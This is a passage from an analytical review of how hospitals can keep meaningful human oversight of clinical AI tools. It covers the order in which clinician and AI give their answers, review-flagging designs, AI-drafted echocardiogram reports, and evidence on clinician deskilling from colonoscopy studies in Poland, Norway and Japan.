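The experts should judge each case before they see what the AI recommended or what the reviewer decided. Otherwise, the bias that affects the reviewer could affect the experts too.

#### What hospitals do now

Many hospitals seem to do little of this measurement. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review of 22 studies, reports that 47.4% of hospitals did not assess the accuracy of their AI tools and 51.4% had no procedure for assessing bias. It also describes models whose scores for distinguishing patients with a condition from those without it fell from 0.95 to 0.70 after deployment, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A hospital that relied on the supplier's original figure would miss this decline.

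*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch. Yesil concludes that human oversight vanishes once the software goes live, but the finding doesn't establish this. Papers about building a tool may not describe what the hospital did later, and individual doctors may have kept reviewing outputs without a formal programme. Twelve studies also can't represent all hospitals.

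The guidance that hospitals might follow has a similar gap. Evans (2026) reviewed frameworks for developing and evaluating clinical decision support software and found none that suggested involving health professionals in monitoring after launch. Yet a nurse may be the first to notice that a tool has started flagging every patient from one ward. She needs somewhere to report it, and someone has to compare her report with the monthly sample.

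That person also needs the power to act. Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to name people who can pause a tool and require them to order a new audit after any major update or warning sign. Because the audit needs the supplier's cooperation, they advise hospitals to buy a tool only if the supplier grants access to logs and the right to run silent tests.

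## Designing the review step

If a hospital plants errors to test its reviewers and they miss half, the fault may lie in the review step rather than the reviewers. A radiologist may catch an error on one screen and approve the same error on another, depending on factors that the designer controls: whether she has already committed to an answer, what the software shows her, how much of the report it has already written and how many cases are waiting.

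### Who answers first

A clinician who sees the AI's answer before forming her own may anchor on it, meaning that her judgement shifts towards it. The obvious remedy is cognitive forcing, in which she records her own judgement first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026).

In the winter of 2024–25, 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, each had an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each case they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. GPT-4, which the researchers had customised with written instructions, analysed the case, then produced a table that compared its diagnoses with the physician's and criticised both.

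Of the 70 physicians, 27 saw the AI's analysis before they answered. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary references, then read the AI's analysis and decided whether to revise. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| AI's analysis first | 85% |
| Physician's answer first | 82% |
| AI alone | 87% |

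The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which is apparently the median.

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which would affect a patient most, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). That was a secondary comparison, so the result needs confirming.

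The 75% comes from the first answers of the 43 physicians who later saw the AI's analysis. Their rise to 82% therefore combines the effect of the AI with the effect of a second look at the case. A group that reconsidered its answers without AI would have separated the two effects.

#### Why answering first did not help

Schlicker and colleagues also found no benefit from cognitive forcing in their heart sound experiment, but under nearly opposite conditions. Everett and colleagues' AI was usually right, so a physician who deferred to it usually gained. In the last block of the heart sound experiment, the AI was always wrong. People who had answered first still gave up correct answers, so recording a judgement evidently doesn't make a clinician stick to it.

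Amoei and colleagues also cite a 2014 trial in which cognitive forcing did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors. That trial is weaker evidence here because it dealt with biases in the students' own reasoning, years before clinicians could consult language models.

Amoei and colleagues want clinicians to record their own judgement in every case before seeing the AI's. If the two disagree, an independent second clinician would decide. The best argument for this rule is that the hospital can learn how well its clinicians do without the AI and which cases need another look. Trials so far give little reason to expect that recording the clinician's judgement first would, by itself, improve decisions.

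#### Keeping the two answers separate

The AI can also anchor on the clinician's answer. As described earlier, the AI in Everett and colleagues' trial tended to repeat the clinician's diagnoses when it answered second, despite instructions to analyse the case before considering the clinician's answer. Its suggestions included all of the clinician's next steps in 52% of sampled cases when it answered second, compared with 24% when it answered first. The sample covered only two of the six written cases.

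Telling physicians to answer first was also unreliable. Six of the 43 who were supposed to do so did not always follow the procedure. Some, for example, gave the AI the case without their own answers. A hospital should therefore build the order into the software. The AI analyses the case and stores its result, the clinician enters her answer, and only then does the software show her both.

Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's output spent 57 seconds longer on each case, although the difference could be due to chance. Excluding the six who had not followed the procedure raised the difference to 92 seconds. At 40 cases a day, that adds between 38 minutes and about an hour. A department that cannot spare the time could require a first answer in a random tenth of cases, which would still give it a record of unassisted performance.

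### What the screen shows

#### Warning cues

A screen could tell the clinician which outputs to distrust. Qazi and colleagues tested this with 72 physicians who had completed AI training. The physicians assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

One group of physicians saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was the average of assessments by three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

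A gain of 7.6 points is useful for something a clinician can read in a second or two. It is also substantial compared with the 14 points by which planted errors lowered scores in the earlier trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan, although the two trials used different models. But physicians in the later trial saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the results don't show which one helped. The benchmark figure might even do harm if it makes clinicians doubt themselves, as Schlicker and colleagues suspected in their experiment.

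The traffic light can also be wrong. Suppose that software produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and that the light turns red for 60% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the correct ones. It then shows 125 red lights, 95 of them false alarms, and gives 20 wrong outputs a green light. Suppose also that the reviewer catches 25 of the 50 errors without the light, and 24 of the 30 errors marked red with it. Her total with the light then depends on how carefully she still checks the green outputs.

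| Share of green-lit errors she catches | Total errors caught, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| 50%, as before | 34 |
| 25% | 29 |
| None | 24 |

If she stops checking green outputs, the light leaves her slightly worse off than before. These figures are invented, and the 7.6-point gain cannot show which row is closest to reality because it is an average over all cases. The omission errors in the prescribing experiment described earlier give some reason for concern. A green light could have a stronger effect than a missing alert, since it signals that the output is probably safe.

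A rating produced by three models can still be confidently wrong. If all three learned the same outdated treatment from similar medical texts, they would agree with a recommendation to use it, and the light would be green. A hospital that uses such a light should therefore include some errors that get a green light among its planted test cases. It could also show only amber and red, although clinicians might soon read the absence of a warning as approval.

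#### Explanations

Many systems explain their outputs, for example by highlighting part of a scan or listing the findings behind a diagnosis. An explanation helps a clinician reject a wrong output only if it is less convincing than an explanation for a correct output would be. With language models, it often isn't. Amoei and colleagues point out that an invented reference or a confident wrong answer reads much like a correct one.

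Everett and colleagues' system explained its own reasoning and criticised the physician's. Among physicians who answered before seeing its analysis, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they read it and fell in 12 (8%). The explanations did not prevent these declines, but since every physician received explanations, the trial can't show whether more or fewer answers would have got worse without them.

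Amoei and colleagues also cite a 2021 study of AI explanations by Bansal and colleagues. In that study, people working with AI did better than both the people alone and the AI alone only under specific conditions. The participants were crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, so the study is only indirect evidence about doctors.

Users' opinions are a poor guide to whether explanations work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts who checked an AI's grading of student tests said they needed insight into how it reached its decisions. In a study by Everett and colleagues, nearly all the physicians said that seeing the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their own list of diagnoses. Neither result shows that people caught more errors.

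An exchange in Everett and colleagues' trial suggests that a useful explanation makes factual claims that physicians can check against the case notes. The AI had listed fever as a finding, but a physician noticed that the notes gave the patient's temperature as 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold of 100.4°F (38°C).

An explanation should therefore list the facts the output depends on, each with its source and date. For the blood thinner recommendation discussed earlier, the screen could show the kidney result and the date of the test. It should also list what the software did not have, such as any record of falls, because a recommendation can cite only correct facts and still be wrong if a relevant one is missing.

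### Signing a draft or building the answer

Much medical software now writes the whole report and leaves the clinician to correct and sign it. The AI ECHO INSIGHT trial tested this with heart ultrasounds. Kaiser Permanente's registration of the trial, *AI ECHO INSIGHT RCT for Automated Echo Reporting*, lists a planned enrolment of 1,200 patients with existing scans. The trial assigned each scan to the AI, a sonographer (the technician who normally performs the scan) or a cardiologist for a first draft of the report. A different cardiologist, who did not know the source of the draft, then finalised the report.

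The researchers presented their results in November 2026, before peer review. Cardiologists substantially changed 50.6% of AI drafts and 49.7% of human drafts (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI may help cardiologists review echocardiogram reports faster*), so the AI drafts met the trial's standard for being comparable to human ones. The cardiologists could not tell AI drafts from human ones (Buzby, 2026, *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time*).

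These cardiologists clearly did not sign every report unchanged. But in the trial, a report counted as substantially changed if a cardiologist altered any one of 15 parameters, even by one grade of severity, so many of the changes may have mattered little to the patient.

The rate of changes is also a poor measure of accuracy. O'Sullivan quotes Rigved Tadwalkar, a cardiologist not involved in the trial, who told Medical News Today that it lacked an independent measure of whether the diagnoses were right. The cardiologists judged drafts they had already read. If a draft called a severely narrowed valve moderate and the cardiologist accepted that, the error counted in the draft's favour.

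#### What the average conceals

The 49.7% for human drafts combines sonographers with cardiologists. Tadwalkar said the AI performed about as well as sonographers but less well than cardiologists. It was better at assessing how strongly the heart pumps and worse at assessing aortic stenosis and the pressures on the right side of the heart. He warned that a draft that understates aortic stenosis could delay a valve replacement. The cardiologists in Playford and colleagues' study missed about a fifth of severe cases without AI, so a reviewer may not catch the error.

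The time an AI draft saves a cardiologist depends on whether they already start from a sonographer's draft. Cardiologists took an average of 4.6 minutes to finalise an AI draft, compared with 8.5 minutes to produce a report without AI. Tadwalkar called this comparison a little misleading, because cardiologists often start from a sonographer's draft, which took only eight seconds longer to finalise than an AI draft. A cardiologist who reads 40 scans a day would therefore save about two and a half hours if they now work without a draft, but about five minutes if they now use sonographers' drafts. A hospital that already has sonographers' drafts would mainly save the sonographers' time.

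#### Leaving the decisive fields blank

Every final report in AI ECHO INSIGHT began as a draft, so the trial cannot show how much a draft influences the cardiologist who reads it, or whether she would catch more by working from the images alone.

AI software could draft only part of a report, filling in what it does well, such as routine measurements, and leaving the decisive judgements blank for the clinician. For a heart ultrasound, the cardiologist would grade the aortic valve from the images before seeing the software's grade. If the grades differed, she would look again or ask a colleague.

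This arrangement uses cognitive forcing only where an error would matter most, so it takes less time than asking clinicians for a complete first answer. Tao and colleagues' trial in China gives it some indirect support, because specialists there wrote their own notes and showed no sign of copying the chatbot's report. Planted cases could test whether a partly blank report leads clinicians to catch more errors.

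### Which cases get a full check

Suppose that software produces 100 outputs a day and a full check takes three minutes. Checking everything would take five hours, but the reviewer has one. She can give every output 36 seconds or give 20 outputs a full check. If five of the 100 are wrong, her options look like this:

| How she spends her time | Outputs fully checked | Wrong outputs among them |
|---|---|---|
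| One hour, 36 seconds each | 0 | 0 |
| One hour, 20 outputs chosen at random | 20 | 1 on average |
| One hour, 20 outputs chosen by a flag that captures 60% of the wrong ones | 20 | 3 |
| Five hours, every output | 100 | 5 |

Random selection is a weak way to catch errors. On about a third of days, the 20 randomly selected outputs would include none of the wrong ones. A 36-second look at every output would do as well if it caught one error in five. To match the flag, it would have to catch three in five, assuming that a full check always finds the error.

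Checking everything quickly is also unpleasant. Faas and colleagues gave participants 20 minutes to review 82 graded answers, just under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for mistakes the AI was likely to make or to concentrate on borderline grades. Some also liked to focus on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, but choosing which patients' cases to review this way would be dangerous. The participants were computer scientists and psychologists, but a doctor with 36 seconds per case would probably have similar difficulties.

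#### Where a flag can come from

Amoei and colleagues propose two sets of triggers for closer review. Some concern the patient, such as a rare disease, unusual symptoms or an urgent condition. Others concern the model, such as citations that don't support its answer or different answers when it runs again on the same case. Everett and colleagues saw this inconsistency when their AI gave different physicians different diagnoses for identical cases. Software could run each case three times and flag differing answers without using a clinician's time, but this check would miss any error the model repeats in all three runs.

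A flag should also reflect how much harm an error could do. An output with a 5% chance of causing a fatal overdose should get a full check before one with a 20% chance of recommending the wrong skin cream.

The rule for flagging a case for review can be very simple. UltraSight's *Novice Users Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Cardiac Ultrasound Images With AI Guidance* (2026), a company announcement of a peer-reviewed study, describes 496 patients whose hearts were scanned by students with four hours of training. AI interpreted the scans, and a physician reviewed only the 15.1% that it called abnormal or could not interpret. About one in 500 of the patients cleared by this process had a weakly pumping heart, but that figure depends on how rare the condition is. If only 3% of the patients had it, software that cleared everyone would be right 97% of the time. The share of weak hearts that the process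 found would be more informative.

#### The outputs that nobody checks

In the example with the flag, 80 outputs a day take effect without a full check, and two of them are wrong. If clinicians approved these 80 with a single click, the system would still be autonomous for those patients. Where a wrong output could cause serious harm, the hospital has to staff the other four hours of review or send fewer cases through the software.

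The reviewer should also check a few of the 80 unflagged cases at random. Checking two a day would take six more minutes and cover 500 cases over 250 working days, with 12 or 13 errors among them on average. Without these checks, the hospital would learn only about errors the flag had caught, and the flag would appear to catch every error.

A flag saves little time if the clinician must also answer first in every case, as Amoei and colleagues recommend. If she needs three minutes per case to form her own judgement, 100 cases take five hours with or without flags. Requiring a first answer is more practical for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, while flagging is more practical for a long list of mostly routine ones.

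### Inspecting the four conditions

A hospital may describe all these choices well in its policy and still leave the reviewer unable to act on what she sees. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises the four conditions that van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen consider necessary for human judgement to protect patients. An assessor can derive a specific check from each condition.

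| Condition | What to inspect | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | Ask the reviewer what mistakes the product tends to make and which patients its makers did not test it on, then compare her answers with the supplier's documents | She has never seen one of its wrong outputs |
| Time to assess outputs | Divide the minutes available for review by the number of outputs, and compare the result with the time a full check takes | She has 36 seconds for a three-minute check |
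| Authority to challenge | Trace the last 20 overrides to see whether each one stood and who had to justify it | Managers ask for reasons only when she disagrees |
| Ability to intervene | Reject an output in a test copy of the system and follow the correction to everyone who uses the result | The pharmacy received the order before she saw it |

Software logs can show how long a reviewer had a draft open before approving it. A 500-word draft takes about two minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so a reviewer who approves it after 20 seconds has not read it all. A longer time does not prove that she read it all, because she may have left the draft open while she took a phone call.

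It is harder to check whether reviewers have the authority to override the AI system if none of them has done so. The assessor can then ask a reviewer to reject the system's output on a planted case and see how colleagues respond. Even clinicians who have this authority in writing may be reluctant to use it if they expect to be liable for any override that turns out badly.

One person must meet all four conditions at the same time. A junior doctor may meet them on a quiet morning but not at 3 a.m., when she is covering four wards and the only colleague who knows the software is asleep. The assessor should therefore visit during the busiest shift or the one with the fewest staff.

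Faas and colleagues describe a similar list by Sterz and colleagues, who require that an overseer has enough knowledge, the power to intervene, control over her own behaviour and the motivation to do the job properly. The table leaves out the last two, but an exhausted or bored reviewer can miss errors even with enough time and authority. An assessor can look for this by comparing the share of planted errors that reviewers catch at the start and end of a shift. Telling reviewers which of their corrections prevented harm might help keep them motivated.

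The assessor also needs to know what the review is for. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding goals. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection requires her to notice wrong outputs. What they call synergy requires her to also accept correct outputs, and to do both well enough that she and the AI together do better than either alone. A department with a good plan for software outages has prepared for a handover, but its staff may still miss a wrong dose.

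Van de Sande and colleagues apply their conditions from the time a hospital buys a system until the system is retired. Inspection should start before the hospital signs the contract, because training will not help if the product cannot hold back an output until someone approves it. The hospital also needs a way to treat patients if it has to switch the system off.

### When review is only symbolic

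*Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026) summarises a *Lancet* Viewpoint in which Abulibdeh and colleagues doubt that better conditions for individual reviewers would be enough. Time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce review to a quick approval. They also argue that AI can spread existing inequalities on an unprecedented scale, and that a single reviewer can't be expected to notice harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once.

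An individual reviewer has little chance of noticing that software is wrong more often for a small group of patients, even if the reviewer catches every error. Suppose that software is wrong for 5% of patients overall but for 20% of older women from one ethnic minority, who make up 2% of patients. If it produces 100 outputs a day, about two concern these women, and an average of 0.4 are wrong. If ten reviewers share the work, each sees about one such error every five weeks.

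Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three remedies. Each has a cost, which the example of 100 outputs a day can help to estimate.

Clinicians could discuss each flagged case together and weigh the AI's answer alongside their own opinions. If 20 cases were flagged and one hour of staff time was available, two clinicians discussing each case for five minutes would use 200 minutes of staff time, more than three times what was available. A hospital could spend that much time on decisions about life support but not on routine prescriptions. Discussion can also spread an error if everyone has already seen the AI's answer, so each clinician should record her own view before seeing it.

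Their second remedy is governance owned by the community, with the authority to suspend a harmful system. This body could find the pattern in the example if analysts gave it error rates for each group of patients. It would need money for those analysts and for its members' time. Suspending the system would cost much more, because staff would have to do the software's work. If each case took them six minutes, 100 cases a day would take ten hours, and a hospital that had cut its staff after installing the software might not have those hours. The power to suspend a system is therefore little use unless the hospital keeps enough people who can do the work.

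The third is to move liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. This would mostly change who pays for harm, although suppliers might raise their prices and insurers their premiums. It would also change hospitals' incentives. When the clinician is liable, a hospital loses little by giving her one hour for five hours of work. If the hospital had to pay for the errors she missed, it would have a financial reason to fund the other four hours or send her fewer cases.

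## Keeping clinicians able to decide without the system

A hospital can suspend its software only if its staff can still do the work. Reviewers need the same skill every day to recognise wrong outputs. They keep it by doing the work themselves, and the software takes over much of that work.

A decline in clinicians' skill can stay hidden for a long time. In Amoei and colleagues' hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases, clinicians working alone were right in 60 of the 75 cases that the AI got wrong. If their accuracy on such cases fell from 80% to 60%, they could correct only about 45. The AI would still be right in the other 925 cases, so the department's overall results would barely change until the software got worse.

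Deskilling happens when clinicians lose a skill because they rely on a system. Never-skilling happens when trainees don't acquire the skill because a system did the work during their training. A hospital can detect deskilling by comparing a clinician's results with her earlier ones. A trainee who has always used the system has no results from before she used it, so the hospital has to compare her with people who learned without it. Those people, who would also have to teach her, become scarcer every year.

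### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced AI between 25 November and 14 December 2021. The software marks suspected growths on the screen during the procedure. Because the centres were in a randomised trial, it switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the doctors kept working both with and without it.

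The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

Endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 unassisted colonoscopies (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the introduction (odds ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.89).

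The number of advanced adenomas, which are larger or more abnormal, hardly changed, going from 0.062 to 0.063 per colonoscopy, so the doctors probably missed mostly small growths, which are less likely to become dangerous.

#### Rival explanations

The centres performed 795 eligible procedures in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Tired or hurried doctors find less, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each inspection took. But Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The extra procedures may have replaced screening that the study did not count, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than the number of eligible procedures did.

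A change in the patients is harder to rule out. People from a waiting list may have had less urgent symptoms and fewer adenomas. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The analysis adjusted for both differences, but could not fully adjust for the reason for the colonoscopy, which was missing from the records of 37% of patients.

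Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones, may also have contributed. Rates fell by 8.4 and 12.1 points at the two centres where they were initially highest, while the published counts imply falls of about one and four points at the other two. Regression could explain why rates fell more at some centres than others, but it explains the fall across all four less well, because the centres were not chosen for high initial rates.

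Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the colonoscopies done with AI, which is also below the original 28.4%, although a randomised trial of the same device had found a relative increase of about 20%. Both rates would be low if the later patients had fewer adenomas. Deskilling could also lower both rates if doctors had begun to wait for the software's marks even when it was on. The study cannot separate these explanations because it has no group of doctors who never used AI. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

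Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost a skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue against an ordinary change over time because such experienced endoscopists would be unlikely to change much in a few months. By the same reasoning, the endoscopists are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like. A change in attention is more plausible. Fortune (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, partly blamed overreliance. Budzyń and colleagues also cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they used AI.

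### Studies that found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

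| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors (100–1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the software was removed. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end of that interval would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out an effect nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial could also have missed a decline in finding growths under 5 mm, because it did not count them. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, which suggests that they never relied on it much.

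Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the effect might fade once doctors stop using the software. A temporary effect would still matter to a hospital, which needs its doctors' unassisted skill on the day the software fails.

A Japanese study does not fit that explanation well. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Its 53 endoscopists (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026) were therefore using AI throughout, as in Poland, yet their detection without it did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI was introduced continued to improve in the rooms without it, while the others showed no significant change. The researchers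 matched patients on their characteristics but did not randomise them, and ordinary learning over the three years could have hidden some loss of skill.

Sánchez found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study and classifies it as an early signal. The Norwegian and Japanese results seem to weaken the case for a large and general loss of skill. But all three studies concern colonoscopy, and none tests whether using a chatbot every day makes a doctor worse at diagnostic reasoning.

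### Trainees

To measure never-skilling, researchers would have to train some doctors with AI and others without it, then test both groups unassisted. The Norwegian trial comes closest, but its seven inexperienced doctors had each performed at least 100 colonoscopies before they used the software, and the trial had no comparison group that kept learning without AI. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer procedures in the final phase. The group's results give no sign of harm, but they cannot show what would happen to a doctor who used AI from the first day of training.

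Jason Dominitz, who led a large study of the same kind of software at the US Veterans Health Administration (VA), asks whether trainees will learn to look for green boxes instead of polyps. He raises the question in GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*.

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Large language models in emergency medicine education* that trainees who use a language model just to get answers may weaken their ability to list possible diagnoses and revise them as new facts arrive. Their review of 53 studies also describes how a model can generate practice cases of rare emergencies, such as poisonings, that trainees might not see during their rotations. A model could therefore give trainees more or less practice, depending on whether they work out the answers themselves.

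#### What German trainees report

In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in south-western Germany between March and June 2026. Fifteen used AI at least several times a week, mostly free applications on their own devices. Fourteen used it for ideas, such as diagnoses they had not considered, and nine used it to check an assessment they had already made.

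Eleven feared that doctors would lose the ability to think independently or critically, and eight feared a loss of factual knowledge. One said their memory was already getting worse because everything was easy to look up. Four expected doctors to learn more narrowly, by asking about the case at hand instead of reading a whole chapter.

Nine trainees said they relied on their own medical knowledge to judge the model's answers. One explained that to notice a mistake, "I have to have a certain amount of knowledge". Trainees are therefore least able to check a chatbot on the subjects they most need to learn, and in general practice there is often no senior doctor nearby to ask. Three trainees admitted that an answer had strongly influenced them or nearly done so.

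The interviews show how these trainees use AI and what worries them, which helps researchers decide what to test. They cannot show whether anyone's reasoning got worse, because Dreher and colleagues did not test the trainees' skill, and a person who never learned something may not notice its absence. The counts also don't indicate how common these views are. The researchers contacted 48 trainees and sought variety among them, and everyone they recruited used AI. Trainees may also have overstated how carefully they check its answers.

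### What a hospital can do

#### Scheduled work without AI

The simplest measure is to switch the software off for some sessions, but some patients would be worse off. In the VA study, the adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 facilities that received AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 that did not, a difference of about five points. At that difference, an endoscopist who performs 100 of her 1,000 yearly colonoscopies without AI would find adenomas in about five fewer patients. If the VA did the same for a tenth of the roughly 240,000 colonoscopies it performs each year, nearly 1,200 fewer patients would have an adenoma found.

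The number may overstate the harm to these patients. In a Spanish screening programme described in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, AI helped doctors find more small growths but made no difference to how often they found advanced ones (34.8% of procedures with AI and 34.6% without).

No one knows whether such sessions preserve skill. The Polish doctors did 47% of their later procedures without AI, far more than a hospital would normally schedule, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused that fall, regular unassisted work did not prevent it. The Japanese doctors also divided their work between rooms with and without AI, and their performance did not decline.

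The measure is failing if results in the unassisted sessions keep falling. Another warning sign is doctors swapping out of those sessions or booking easy patients into them.

#### Audits of unassisted performance

Sánchez proposes auditing how well clinicians perform without the system, and says researchers still have to validate the idea. An audit does not preserve a skill, but a hospital can use it to check whether the other measures work.

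Routine results are a poor basis for auditing one doctor. The number of procedures needed in each period, for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂, is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, n is about 820 unassisted colonoscopies. A doctor who does ten a week would take more than a year and a half to do that many. In the Polish study, the average endoscopist contributed 42 before AI was introduced and 34 afterward, so only the pooled result is of much use.

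A test set works better where clinicians read stored images. To detect a fall from 80% to 60% in the share of abnormal scans that a radiologist recognises, the hospital needs about 80 abnormal scans for each test. With an equal number of normal scans and six minutes per scan, the test takes 16 hours. A department could spread this over a year or test for larger falls with fewer scans.

If clinicians' test scores hold steady while their unassisted results in the clinic decline, the audit no longer measures ordinary work. An audit also fails if a poor result doesn't lead to extra practice or supervision.

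#### Recording a judgement first

Cognitive forcing has not reliably improved decisions in trials, but it may still be useful as practice. A radiologist who grades a scan before seeing the AI's grade exercises her skill, and the patient still benefits from the software. Everett and colleagues measured the added time at about a minute per case.

No trial described here tested whether recording an answer before seeing the software's preserves skill. Budzyń and colleagues list it among the remedies researchers should study. It is harder to do in colonoscopy, because the software marks growths while the doctor is looking for them, so she has no natural moment to record her own answer first.

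The hospital should monitor clinicians' first answers. If the answers become shorter and quicker, or if clinicians increasingly enter "uncertain" and wait for the software, the clinicians are no longer practising their own judgement. A fall in the accuracy of first answers would show that the practice is not enough.

#### Delaying AI in training

A hospital could withhold AI until a trainee can do the task alone. Trainees seem to gain most from the software, so their patients would lose most from the delay. In Norway, the inexperienced doctors' polyp detection rose by 7.6 points with AI. *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice* reports a much larger difference among five trainees, who found adenomas in 51.5% of procedures with AI and 27.2% without. That comparison included only 114 procedures, which the researchers did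 not assign at random. A hospital might reduce the loss by showing the software's marks only to the supervisor, who could point out a growth after the trainee has passed it.

The evidence for delaying trainees' access to the system is indirect. Pedersen and colleagues cite research suggesting that trainees need about 325 colonoscopies in men and 539 in women to reach an adequate detection rate. If access depended on those numbers, a trainee who does 250 a year would wait well over a year. It makes more sense to grant access when a trainee's unassisted results reach the required standard, because people learn at different speeds.

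Delay is easiest to enforce for software built into hospital equipment and will be much harder to enforce for chatbots, as the German trainees' use of their own phones shows. If trainees can give a polished written list of diagnoses but can't give one when a supervisor questions them at the bedside, they probably aren't following the delay. For language models, supervisors may have more success asking trainees to commit to a diagnosis and defend it before they consult a model.

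### When a skill may lapse

These measures take time and sometimes harm patients, so a hospital shouldn't try to preserve every skill. Doctors no longer need to count blood cells by hand, and Nigam Shah was glad to stop. Dominitz compares AI in colonoscopy to blind-spot indicators in cars. Drivers may come to depend on the indicators, but the indicators may prevent more accidents than that dependence causes.

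The available figures give this objection some support. Suppose that AI raises detection by 4.9 points when it is on, as in the VA study, and that reliance on AI lowers it by 6.0 points when it is off, as in Poland. Patients would then be worse off overall only if the software were off for more than about 45% of procedures. This is only a rough estimate, because the two studies come from very different settings, but few hospitals have software that is unavailable nearly half the time.

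The calculation assumes that the software keeps working as well as it did in the study whenever it is on. If it starts missing flat growths after an update, doctors who have stopped searching for themselves will miss them too. A hospital can therefore let a skill lapse safely only if it can detect the system's failures by other means and has a fallback that works in time.

The blood cell counter meets both conditions. A laboratory can check the machine by running samples with known counts through it, and can send patients' samples to another machine if it breaks down. Neither step requires a doctor who can count cells quickly.

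AI for colonoscopy currently meets neither condition. No one can tell that day that a growth was missed, and any resulting cancer may appear years later. If the software fails during the procedure, the fallback is the endoscopist's own ability to spot growths, which is the skill that relying on the software may weaken. A hospital could postpone a routine colonoscopy until the software is working again, but not one for a patient who is bleeding heavily.

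Autonomous eye screening is an intermediate case because only some clinicians need to keep the skill. A family doctor doesn't need to read retinal photographs if specialists regularly check a sample of the software's results and can take over the reading when it breaks down. If those specialists also came to rely on the software, the clinic would lose both its check and its fallback.

Before a hospital lets its clinicians lose a skill, it should switch the software off for a day, with extra staff on hand, to see whether the fallback can handle the work. A second AI system is a poor fallback if it runs on the same servers and fails at the same time. The hospital also has to stop counting a clinician's approval as a check on errors once she can no longer judge the software's output.

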